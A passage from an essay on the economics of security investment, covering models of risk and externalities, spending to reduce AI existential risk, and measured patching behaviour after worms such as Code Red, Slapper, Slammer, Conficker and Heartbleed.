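Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes from their model. They assume the firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a billion dollars like a certain loss of a million, and they accept that no firm would reason this way about a loss large enough to ruin it. A firm that dislikes risk would spend more. The model also holds attackers' behaviour fixed, although real attackers can move to the weakest target.

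### Harm that falls on other people

A firm in the Gordon-Loeb model counts only its own losses. Anderson argued that much of computer insecurity arises because the people who could protect a system are often not the people who suffer when it fails. His main example is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. This was almost impossible, so banks in those countries grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

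In early 2000, attackers used hijacked computers to flood large websites with traffic. Anderson also repeated the economist Hal Varian's point about these attacks, that a computer owner might pay 100 dollars for software to protect the machine but would hardly pay one dollar to stop it from attacking Amazon.

Using the earlier figures, suppose *L* is 1 million dollars for the firm and another 3 million for its customers. The firm ignores the customers' share and spends 45,000, which leaves an expected loss of 50,000 for itself and 150,000 for them. Taking everyone's losses into account, it should spend 95,000. The extra 50,000 would save 100,000, but the customers would get three quarters of that saving.

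If the customers' share rises tenfold, to 30 million, while the firm's own share stays the same, the firm still spends 45,000. Its response elasticity is zero even if it knows exactly how dangerous a breach has become, because all the added danger falls on its customers. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) recounts that Gordon and colleagues added such externalities to the model in 2015. They found that the socially optimal spending exceeds the firm's own optimum by at most 37 per cent of the expected loss to others.

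Customers may fail to get better protection even if they are willing to pay for it. Anderson explained why by comparing security products to used cars. Suppose half the cars on a market are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who offer the average of $2,000 attract only sellers of bad cars, so the price drops to $1,000 and the good cars go unsold. Software buyers have a similar problem because they cannot easily tell a secure product from an insecure one. Software makers also have a strong reason to release products early and fix them later, because the first product to win many users often keeps the market.

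### Protection that depends on the neighbours

A firm can also have less reason to protect itself when the firms it deals with protect themselves poorly. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta in luggage that changed planes at Frankfurt and London without inspection. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag from a careless partner. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modelled this problem in *Interdependent Security* and also applied the model to computer networks.

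Two identical firms each decide whether to invest in security at a cost of *c*. A firm that doesn't invest has a chance *p* of suffering a loss *L* that begins on its own premises. Investing removes that risk. But if the other firm hasn't invested, there is also a chance *q* that a loss will spread from it, which a firm's own investment can't prevent. Each firm can suffer the loss only once.

If the other firm has invested, a firm avoids an expected loss of *pL* by investing too, so it invests whenever *c* is below *pL*. If the other firm has not invested, a firm's expected cost is *c* + *qL* if it invests and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* if it does not, so it invests only if *c* is below *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. The incentive is weaker because a problem that spreads from the other firm may destroy what this firm has paid to protect.

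Kunreuther and Heal use *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 185, so the cost *c* lies between the two limits, 200 and 180. Each cell gives firm A's expected cost, then firm B's.

| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| A does not invest | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If both firms invest, stopping would raise a firm's cost from 185 to 200. If neither invests, going first would raise its cost from 280 to 285. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its decision alone. Two firms that face the same danger and assess it accurately may end up fully protected or not protected at all.

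In this model, defence does not rise smoothly with danger. With the other numbers fixed, neither firm invests when *L* is below 925, and both invest when it is above about 1,028. Between those values, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

On larger computer networks, the trap covers a much wider range of prices. Kunreuther and Heal assume that one infected machine can infect every other machine on the network. If none of the others has protection, the most that an owner will pay for it falls from 180 on a network of two machines to about 77 on a network of ten, and it approaches zero as the network grows. On a network of 50, *L* would have to rise from 1,000 to about 160,000 before any owner would pay 185 to be the first to buy protection. Airlines have less of this problem because a bomb explodes only once. With ten airlines, the most that the first would pay is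 181, almost the same as with two.

The computer version is an extreme case, since few real infections reach every machine. When Kunreuther and Heal apply the model to fires in blocks of flats, they limit the spread, because a fire usually damages only the nearest floors. Interdependence can also strengthen the incentive to protect oneself as well as weaken it. For example, the fewer people around me are vaccinated, the more I gain from being vaccinated.

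Getting out of the trap can be cheap. In the two-firm case, a fine of slightly more than 5 for failing to invest would make investing the better choice whatever the other firm did, so both would invest and neither would have to pay the fine. Making each firm liable for damage that spreads from it would give both an even stronger incentive, but someone would have to prove where the damage began, which took months of forensic work after Lockerbie. An industry association could also require its members to invest together. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to firms that differ from one another and shows when a change by some of them will tip the rest into investing.

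### Why richer societies might buy more safety

A government can order everyone to invest, so the problem looks different for a society that acts as one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled a single planner who decides how much consumption to give up to lower the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent collapse. The level of technology, *A*, sets the most that society could consume. The planner lets people consume a fraction *x* of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, is proportional to

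A^α x^β

where β is greater than both α and 1. Better technology makes the world more dangerous, but giving up consumption makes it safer.

Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and technology doubles. If people keep consuming the same fraction of output, the hazard doubles. If they consume the same amount as before and devote all the new output to safety, the hazard halves. To keep the hazard constant, the planner must cut *x*, the fraction consumed, by about 29 per cent. A society that had been giving up 10 per cent of its output would have to give up about 36 per cent, though its consumption would still be 41 per cent higher than before.

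A fixed share of a growing economy is therefore not enough in this example. Aschenbrenner's earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) showed more generally that if safety spending stays a constant fraction of output, risk stays constant only if a larger economy is exactly as dangerous as a small one.

Whether the planner will agree to give up so much depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. The planner keeps trading consumption for safety until the last unit costs as much welfare as it saves. With this hazard formula, the risk that the planner accepts works out as

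C u′(C) / (βV)

where *C* is consumption, u′(*C*) is the welfare from one more unit of it, and *V* is the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose that each time consumption doubles, an extra unit becomes worth only a quarter as much. Then *C* u′(*C*) halves, and the planner accepts at most half the earlier risk as long as *V* has not fallen. If an extra unit is still worth half as much, *C* u′(*C*) does not change, and the accepted risk falls only if the future has become more valuable. If people tire of consumption more slowly than that, a richer society may accept more risk.

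Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that safety is a luxury. A poor society adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive, so its risk rises. As it grows richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it spends money to reduce the risk. They call this rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution grows and then shrinks as a country develops. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the shift toward reducing risk a "pivot to safety".

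A society that reduces its annual risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand and keeps it there will still eventually suffer one. To have any chance of surviving for ever, it must reduce the risk towards zero fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the best policy can achieve this if extra consumption loses its value fast enough as people get richer. Faster growth may then reduce the total danger by shortening the risky period. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they find that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and could easily be high.

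### What Jones's model implies for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than average annual output.

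How much of that sum to spend depends on what the spending achieves. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years if nobody spends anything on prevention. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that it would be worth spending 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, even with no weight on future generations. He also varied the initial risk:

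| Risk with no spending | Warranted spending, share of annual output | Risk that remains | Removable part of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0.17% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 0.20% |

When the risk doubles from 0.5 to 1 per cent, warranted spending nearly doubles, an elasticity of about 0.93. When the risk doubles again to 2 per cent, the elasticity drops to about 0.55, because each further cut in consumption hurts more. The remaining risk rises each time, but almost all of the increase comes from the half that spending cannot reduce. Jones assumes that the other half shrinks exponentially with spending, much as the breach probability did in Gordon and Loeb's more favourable formula, so a society can keep that half small even if its spending rises less than proportionately with the risk.

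The estimate depends heavily on these guesses. Jones ran 10 million simulations with the initial risk between zero and 2 per cent and a wide range of values for how well spending works. Warranted spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, and it was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations. In a third of them, the best spending was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. A large danger justifies a large budget only if spending can reduce the danger enough. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, warranted spending in the main case falls from 15.8 to 5.9 per cent.

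Jones calculated what a society ought to spend, and he thinks the world is very likely spending too little. His planner bears all the losses from a catastrophe, whereas an AI company bears only a small part of them. He notes that the companies' decisions impose huge externalities and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

### The assumptions behind the pivot to safety

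The risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth depends heavily on how quickly people tire of consumption. In slides on *The AI Dilemma* (2025), Jones calculates the acceptable one-off risk for AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year. It is 33 per cent if each doubling of consumption halves the value of an extra unit, but 2 per cent or less if that value falls somewhat faster. If the same AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases, even the more cautious society should accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because it would be risking lives to save lives. Wealth therefore makes people less willing to risk their lives for more consumption, but does not necessarily make them less willing to do so for longer lives.

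The philosopher David Thorstad disputed the link between risk and consumption. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he thought Aschenbrenner's 2020 model offered the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger. But risk in that model comes from consumption, and he considers new technology a more plausible source of the worst dangers. If so, consuming less does not in itself make a society safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner replied that their newer model meets the criticism because the hazard in it depends directly on technology. They still assume that a society can reduce the hazard by giving up enough consumption and that, when β is greater than α, it can do so faster than technology raises the hazard.

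The assumption of a single planner is harder to defend. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 paper, argued that fear of conquest or of falling behind can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Competition among AI developers may have the same effect. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise note that a lack of coordination could prevent the turn towards safety. They add that if people fix the goals of a very powerful AI system before realising that growth is increasing the risk of extinction, they may underestimate the danger and never take the measures the model predicts.

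Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner adjusts policy continuously as technology advances, and Gordon and Loeb's firm decides everything in a single period, so neither model has a response lag. In practice, people who run computers have to learn about a flaw, obtain the patch and find time to install it, and an attacker may exploit the flaw before they do.

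## Patching before and after the Code Red and Slapper worms

On 18 June 2001, the security company eEye disclosed a flaw in IIS, a Microsoft program that delivers web pages. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. A worm called Code Red began exploiting the flaw on 12 July, but its first version spread slowly because every copy tried the same internet addresses in the same order. A version that picked addresses at random appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. It spread so fast that many machines were infected while someone was installing the patch.

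### Code Red's return

Code Red spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flooded the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then did nothing until the next month. Anyone who had read an analysis of its code could expect it to start spreading again on 1 August. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but the machine could be reinfected unless its owner installed the free patch.

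Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, measured how many of the infected machines were patched. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, they probed a random 10,000 of these machines over the internet to check for the flaw. Up to 31 July, the number of patched machines grew by an average of 1.5 per cent a day, despite heavy news coverage of the worm and its expected return. After the worm began spreading again, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 per cent. This contrast led them to remark that it takes a catastrophe to prompt action.

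The contrast may be less sharp than it looks. The survey began five days after the outbreak, so it missed the immediate reaction. The percentages also count only machines that answered the probe, and some owners protected their machines by disconnecting them. Smith (2001) reported a survey by Netcraft, an internet research company, in which at least 150,000 IIS sites disappeared after Code Red. In most cases someone seemed to have taken the site down or blocked outside traffic. If 32 machines out of 100 have the patch and 50 of the others go offline, the patched share rises to 64 per cent without anyone installing it. The real effect was surely smaller, but disconnected machines could account for part of the measured rise.

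The speed of the worm also suggests that people did a good deal before it returned. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the outbreak as an epidemic. If *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, then

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

where *K* is the number of new victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. A worm that picks addresses at random finds victims more slowly when there are fewer vulnerable machines to hit. *K* was about 1.8 on 19 July and 0.7 on 1 August, so a little under 40 per cent as many machines were vulnerable the second time. Staniford and colleagues concluded, more cautiously, that owners had fixed slightly more than half. The infections that Moore and colleagues counted imply a smaller drop, from 359,000 on the first day of the July outbreak to about 275,000 on the first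 day of the August one, or 23 per cent. The estimates are far apart, but on any of them a substantial share of owners had acted on the threat before it materialised again.

### Competing explanations for August

It is also hard to tell what made the others patch in August, because within a week owners received a prominent warning, the worm returned as predicted and the likely damage became much worse. Microsoft's *Government and Industry Groups Warn “Code Red” Internet Worm Ready for Serious Strike* (2001) describes a joint press conference on 30 July, the day before the worm was due back by Washington time, at which officials and companies urged people to install the patch. On 4 August, an unrelated worm called Code Red II began using the same flaw to install a backdoor, a hidden entrance that lets any attacker who knows about it control the machine. Rhodes told Congress in *Code Red, Code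 Red II, and SirCam Attacks Highlight Need for Proactive Measures* (2001) that victims of this worm should wipe the disk and reinstall all their software.

The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center credited the warnings. In a statement reprinted in *Malicious Software Still Threatens, but Crisis Averted* (2001), it reported that people had applied more than a million patches in a week and that downloads had jumped in the week of 30 July. But the centre was judging its own campaign, and the worm returned that same week. The network researcher claffy, whose organisation ran the patching survey, wrote on 30 July in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* (2001) that the patch rate was "as slow as we feared". Two days later, in *Code Red growth stats* (2001), claffy thought that news coverage had helped slightly.

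### Victims who did not know

Code Red had infected every machine in Moore and colleagues' sample on 19 July. About two thirds of the machines that answered were still unpatched at the end of the month, so infection alone had not led most of these owners to patch. One likely reason is that many owners had not noticed the infection. The number of active infected machines rose around eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office computers that people switched off at night. Companies rarely turn off their real web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that the users of these machines did not know they were running a web server. Windows 2000 Server installed the IIS web server by default.

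Code Red also did little direct damage to the machines it infected beyond defacing some web pages. Most of the trouble came from its scanning traffic, which slowed the internet for everybody. An owner could therefore be a victim without suffering much harm or perceiving any danger. For these owners, the slow patching in July is evidence against the first premise, that people perceive danger in time, but not against the second, that they respond to the danger they perceive.

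Operators with more to lose responded more fully. Netcraft tested Microsoft sites that used encryption, as online shops do, and found that the share vulnerable to Code Red fell from 35 per cent in July to 2 per cent in August. It told Redmond Magazine (2001) that the worm's visibility had led many of these businesses to patch for the first time. Netcraft sold security tests, so it had an interest in publicising weaknesses, though less obviously in reporting that customers had fixed them. Among the encrypted Microsoft sites it was testing for the first time, about 12 per cent had the patch but still contained a working backdoor. According to Information Security News, Netcraft later saw the number of vulnerable sites start to rise again as the shock passed, much as households drop their flood insurance.

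Patching rates also varied about fivefold by country, although the worm and the free patch were the same everywhere. On 14 August, 66 per cent of infected machines in the United Kingdom had the patch, compared with 60 per cent in the United States, 58 in Canada, 56 in Germany, 46 in the Netherlands, 39 in Japan, 37 in Australia, 20 in South Korea, 15 in Taiwan and 13 in China. The overall rate was presumably still rising towards 64 per cent at that point. Moore and colleagues blamed poor communication with countries where people do not speak English. Language could explain the low figures in East Asia, but not why Germany did so much better than Australia. Institutions mattered too, since 81 per cent of infected machines at addresses ending in .edu, mostly American universities, had the patch by the same date.

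### Slapper and the servers that stayed open

A year later, Eric Rescorla could watch defenders from the day a flaw became public. A colleague had warned him that the developers of OpenSSL, a free toolkit that many web servers use to encrypt connections, were about to announce a serious flaw. They announced it on 30 July 2002 and released patches within minutes. *Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) traces the next two months server by server.

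Rescorla found the servers by searching Google for 10,000 dictionary words and keeping the sites that used OpenSSL. Complaints from two administrators about his probes reduced the sample to 891 servers. He tested each one by sending a message one byte longer than allowed. A repaired server rejected the message, while a vulnerable one accepted it and kept running normally.

These servers should have been a favourable case for prompt patching. Their owners had chosen to install security software and mostly used Unix systems, whose administrators had a reputation for experience. The flaw let an attacker take over the whole web server, and suppliers of the main free operating systems had updates ready within two days. Owners could also close the hole by switching off an obsolete version of the encryption protocol, which took a one-line change and a restart. Hardly any did, probably because most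 suppliers' announcements did not mention this option.

About 16 per cent of the servers had a fix within a day, but less than a third had one after two weeks. Rescorla fitted a curve to the percentage still vulnerable after *t* days:

V = 36 × e^(−0.11t) + 60

(Here *e* is again the constant 2.718.) The curve flattens out at 60, so in the model 60 per cent of the servers will not be fixed without a new stimulus. The 36 is roughly the share whose owners will act but have not yet done so. That group shrinks by about 11 per cent a day and halves roughly every six days. The formula gives 68 per cent vulnerable after two weeks and 64 per cent after three, so waiting longer would have achieved little.

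On 13 September, 45 days after the announcement, a worm called Slapper appeared and began exploiting the flaw. Almost 60 per cent of the servers were still vulnerable. A second wave of fixing began, and Rescorla fitted a second curve, with *t* now counted from the worm's appearance:

V = 28 × e^(−Bt) + 33.1

This curve levels off near 33 per cent. The paper gives *B* as 0.008, which is apparently a misprint. At that rate only about 4 per cent of the servers would be fixed in the first three weeks, whereas Rescorla reports that nearly all the fixing in both waves was over by then. A value of 0.08 would fit his description, and would mean that the number of servers still going to be fixed halved about every nine days.

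Rescorla inferred that administrators fell into three roughly equal groups: those who respond when someone announces a flaw, those who respond when an exploit is circulating, and those who never respond. He thought that many in the second group had decided, deliberately or not, to patch only when an attack was under way. Some may have missed the first announcement, but he doubted that this explained most of the delay, because news of the worm travelled through the same channels.

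One detail in the data supports him. Some administrators had recently updated Apache, the web server program, to remove another flaw for which exploits were circulating. Among servers with independent owners, those with an up-to-date Apache had about two and a half times the odds of being fixed after Slapper. Having the newest OpenSSL made no clear difference at that stage, presumably because administrators who always kept it current had already fixed the flaw in August. Rescorla warned against drawing firm conclusions from one flaw.

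Unlike the Code Red survey, this study did not select machines that a worm had already infected. Rescorla did not record which servers Slapper reached, so some owners may have patched after a break-in. But the worm attacked only Linux machines, and everyone else could learn from its announcement that attackers could now use the flaw on a large scale. The second wave of patching looks more like a response to visible attacks on other people than to damage the owners had suffered themselves. This fits the second premise better than the remark about catastrophes does, though these owners still patched only after others had been attacked.

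The figures are not enough to calculate a response elasticity, because nobody asked the administrators how likely they thought an attack was in August or September. Patching also cannot keep rising in proportion to danger, because coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent. Once 40 per cent of servers are patched, coverage can grow by a factor of at most 2.5, even if the danger grows a hundredfold.

### The size of the operator

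Many of the servers belonged to hosting companies, which run websites for their customers. Rescorla grouped servers by the registered owner of their internet addresses, a rough guide to who maintained them. He compared the groups 27 days after the announcement, before Slapper appeared.

| Servers in the sample with the same operator | Share still vulnerable | Number of servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 71% | 673 |
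| 5 to 15 | 50% | 46 |
| 15 to 30 | 33% | 69 |
| 30 to 100 | 15% | 69 |

One plausible reason for the pattern is that a hosting company's work in following security announcements protects many machines, while the owner of a single server must do that work for just one. But the bottom row describes only one company, Verio, so it is weak evidence about large operators in general. Another hosting company, Alabanza, fixed none of its servers in the first four weeks and all of them once Slapper appeared. A few companies control so many machines that one manager's decision can change the total noticeably. Two of the three big drops in the first month happened because Verio and another host, SecureSites, updated their servers.

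### The 40/40 rule

In *AV/FW Adoption Sudies*, a discussion on a mailing list for network operators, the network engineer Sean Donelan (2004) described a pattern he thought he had seen many times, which he called the "40/40 rule". He wrote that about 40 per cent of vulnerable machines get the patch before an exploit appears and another 40 per cent get it afterwards, and that neither the severity of the flaw nor the publicity changed these shares much. The same 40 per cent would patch before the exploit whether it came after six months or two weeks, but they would hurry if it came sooner. He applied the rule to businesses too, treating each team of administrators as one decision-maker, and warned readers not to mistake size for good management.

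If Donelan is right, a more dangerous flaw changes when people patch but not how many do, which would be a serious problem for the second premise. But his post offers only his experience, with no data. Slapper fits the first half of the rule well but the second half less well, because administrators fixed about 40 per cent of servers before the worm and only about 27 per cent after it. Rescorla (2004), in *AV/FW Adoption Sudies*, replied to another contributor that patching had stayed flat from about day 25 until Slapper came out. This agrees with Donelan's view that extra warning time makes little difference once the people who patch promptly have done so.

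Later measurements contradict the first figure of 40 per cent. Dumitraș (2015) reports that between 11 and 100 per cent of machines were still vulnerable when exploits for various flaws became available. The median was 86 per cent, which means no more than 14 per cent had typically been patched. These were end users' machines, which may explain part of the difference from Rescorla's servers, but such a wide range is hard to reconcile with a fixed share of machines being patched before an exploit appears.

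### The case for waiting

Administrators may have good reason to delay, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. For example, OpenSSL's first repaired version, released within an hour of the announcement, let attackers crash a server by sending it invalid data. The next version had trouble compiling on some systems, and the developers replaced it a day later.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this problem into a rule. As a patch ages without complaints, the chance that it is faulty falls. Meanwhile attackers learn about the flaw, so the chance of a break-in rises. An administrator should install the patch at the first time *t* when

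p_fail(t) × R + I ≤ p_breach(t) × H

where p_fail is the chance that the patch causes a failure, *R* the cost of recovering from one, *I* the cost of installing the patch, p_breach the chance of a break-in without it, and *H* the cost of recovering from a break-in.

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Patches existed for 112 of them, and suppliers later revised or withdrew 20 of these, about 18 per cent. Half of the faults came to light within about 17 days. Suppose a new patch has an 18 per cent chance of causing trouble, a break-in costs three times as much to repair as a bad patch, and installation is free. The administrator should then install the patch at once only if the chance of a break-in, p_breach, is at least 6 per cent. A faulty patch will not harm every machine, so the actual threshold would be lower. Beattie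 and colleagues could not estimate p_breach in general because it depends on the site, but from the timing of the faults they suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days. They called delay "a rational choice", but noted that it would work less well if everyone followed their advice, because somebody has to install a patch to discover that it is bad.

Administrators may still overestimate the danger of patching. Shostack, a member of the team, remarked that people remember bad patches and forget good ones. This is another effect of the availability heuristic, but here it discourages people from defending their systems.

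A worm raises the chance of a break-in overnight, so under the rule the same person can be right to wait in August and right to patch in September. The second wave of patching after Slapper is therefore what the optimists would expect from sensible people whose perception of the danger had changed. But fear of a bad patch explains only part of the waiting. The first OpenSSL fixes were 45 days old when Slapper appeared, and Microsoft's patch was 36 days old when Code Red returned. People who were only waiting to see whether the patch was safe should have installed it by then. The rest may not have known about the flaw, or may have put off work that would prove unnecessary if no attack came. Putting it off can make sense for an owner who counts only private costs, but Slapper could use the machines it captured to flood other websites, and *H* does not include that damage.

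Recent studies of highly skilled attackers also question the advice to install every update. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) compared update strategies against campaigns from 2008 to 2020 by advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. Delaying updates by up to a month raised the odds of compromise fivefold over updating immediately. But organisations that updated only in response to known vulnerabilities fared about as well as those that installed every new version after a delay. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) concludes that rushing only for disclosed vulnerabilities is "perfectly rational". That would not excuse owners who did not patch until Slapper appeared, since OpenSSL's developers had disclosed the flaw more than six weeks earlier.

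Defenders who wait for an attack also need it to leave them time to respond. Code Red took 14 hours to infect most of the machines it could reach, while administrators who fixed their servers after Slapper took weeks to do so. Staniford and colleagues calculated that a worm carrying a prepared list of targets could infect nearly all vulnerable machines in tens of seconds, too fast for people to respond. Team Cymru's *ToolShell, SharePoint, and the Death of the Patch Window* reports that attackers now tend to start exploiting a vulnerability within three hours of the publication of exploit code.

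Both worms exploited flaws that gave an attacker control of the machine, so they don't show whether people fix such flaws sooner than milder ones. Rescorla's data allow one small comparison with a less serious bug, which caused crashes. Four weeks after the OpenSSL announcement, fewer than 5 per cent of his servers had the later version that also fixed this bug. But the bug also got less publicity, and some suppliers never issued a fix for it. Separating the effect of severity from these other influences would require data on many more flaws.

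## Whether more dangerous flaws are fixed faster

If owners defended their systems in proportion to the danger, they would patch the worst flaws soonest. Six well-known cases allow a rough check. The table shows the share of affected systems that were unpatched around the time of the attack and the share unpatched later, or a count of machines if no share is available. A dash means there is no figure.

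| Case | Patch | Attack | Unpatched around the attack | Unpatched later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | At least 75,000 machines | – |
| Conficker | October 2008 | From November 2008 | About a third in January 2009 | Nearly a million machines still infected after six years |
| Heartbleed | 7 April 2014 | Within a day | 21–48% after two days | 6–13% after eight weeks |
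| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | – | At least 91,000 machines a month later |
| NotPetya | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | – | Perhaps 10% of Windows systems in August |
| Log4Shell | December 2021 | Days before the patch | All | – |

These figures describe different groups of machines, so small differences between them mean little. But in four of the six cases, owners had between a few weeks and six months to install a free patch, and a great many did not.

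Even a severe and famous flaw can take a long time to fix if the owners of affected systems first have to find it. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. Attackers were exploiting the flaw before Log4j's developers released a fixed version. Many owners did not know they had Log4j, because it came inside products they had bought.

### Slammer and the "critical" label

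The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had offered the patch for six months and labelled it "critical" (Panko, 2003, *Slammer*). *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) recorded about 75,000 infected addresses, which it treats as a minimum. The worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It carried no destructive code, but it produced so much traffic that airlines cancelled flights and some cash machines stopped working.

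Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is very fast by human standards. The blocking relieved the congestion, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Administrators who put off patching until they saw an attack, as many did with Slapper, would have had no time to act.

The "critical" label may also have been little help to administrators deciding which patches to install first. On 9 August 2005, Microsoft had six new patches available and labeled three of them critical. Within days, the Zotob worm was exploiting one of the three flaws. Schneier wrote in *The Zotob Worm* that the fix for it had been "just another patch" before the weekend and was the most urgent job in the building by Monday. Large companies could not install everything at once because they feared bad patches. If half of a month's patches are labeled critical, an administrator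 who takes severity seriously still has to guess which flaw attackers will exploit.

### Conficker's long decline

Conficker spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had only just patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) attributes the worm's growth partly to slow patching, since a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then a new version could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. It turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs on infected machines, so owners who relied on automatic repair lost it without noticing.

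An industry group largely cut off the worm's operators by taking over the internet domains that infected machines contacted for instructions. Researchers could then count the machines still contacting those domains. Infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a median of 37 per cent a year across 62 countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

Germany, Australia, Japan and several other countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn infected customers and clean their machines. Asghari and his co-authors found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. Countries with better-developed computing and less unlicensed software had fewer infections at the peak. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the copy.

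Providers may have ignored Conficker because its operators could no longer use it. That would be a proportionate response to a danger that seemed to have passed, but some danger remained, because a machine that one worm can infect is often open to others. About 15 per cent of the internet addresses that Asghari and colleagues linked to GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious network of hijacked machines, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6 per cent when they compared the addresses day by day, a method less likely to mistake different machines that used the same address for one machine.

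### One flaw and two repairs

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption toolkit that Slapper had exploited. It let anyone read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or the secret key that a website uses to prove its identity. The developers announced the flaw and released a patch on 7 April 2014, and attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within 24 hours.

In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites and estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of those offering encrypted connections were vulnerable at first. Two days after the announcement the figure was 11.5 per cent, which means owners had fixed between 52 and 79 per cent of the affected sites. All of the 100 most popular sites were safe by then. Progress slowed sharply after two weeks, much as it had with the OpenSSL flaw of 2002, and the figure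 was 3.1 per cent by 4 June.

The earlier flaw was arguably worse, because it let an attacker take over the server instead of just reading its memory. Yet owners in Rescorla's sample had fixed less than a third of their servers after two weeks, so severity cannot explain why they were slower. Heartbleed was easier to exploit and got far more publicity, including its own website. Popular sites also tend to have more staff than the small sites that made up much of Rescorla's sample, and patching tools had improved in the 12 years between the two flaws. Two flaws are too few to tell how much each of these differences mattered.

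Comparing two responses to Heartbleed avoids most of these problems. Patching the server stopped further leaks, but an attacker who had already copied the secret key could still impersonate the site. Security experts therefore advised owners to create a new key and replace the certificate, the file that certifies that the key belongs to the site. Within a month, owners patched 73 per cent of the sites that were vulnerable on 9 April, but replaced the certificates of only 10 per cent. Of the sites that got a new certificate, 14 per cent kept the old key, so the replacement gave them no protection.

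Patching Heartbleed and replacing certificates involved the same owners, severity and publicity. But replacing a certificate took extra work, and StartCom, which gave certificates away, charged customers to cancel them. Owners could also hope that nobody had stolen their key, and Durumeric's team suspected that this uncertainty put them off. After a 2008 bug in the Debian operating system left keys that attackers could certainly guess, owners made the main repair more slowly than they later patched Heartbleed, but they replaced certificates faster than they did after Heartbleed.

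Owners of *extended validation* certificates pay for a stricter identity check, in which the issuer verifies the organisation behind a site. Even so, weeks after the announcement, they had not reissued 67 per cent of the vulnerable certificates, according to *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014).

Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, the researchers began writing to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They sent the messages in two waves so that they could compare operators who had been warned with those who had not yet been. The warning increased patching by 47 per cent. The flaw had not changed, so at least some of the delay came from operators who did not know, or had not taken in, that their servers were exposed. This is stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparisons for the worms, and it supports the optimists' view that better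 perception of danger brings more defence. But national centres sent warnings about Conficker without any visible effect. A server operator who gets a message about a specific machine may be better able to act than a household whose internet provider may never have passed the warning on.

### The six weeks between WannaCry and NotPetya

The attacks of 2017 come closest to a natural test of whether one disaster leads people to prepare for the next. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools developed by the US National Security Agency. One of them exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed in March. According to Microsoft, the WannaCry worm then used the published code against machines that still lacked the patch.

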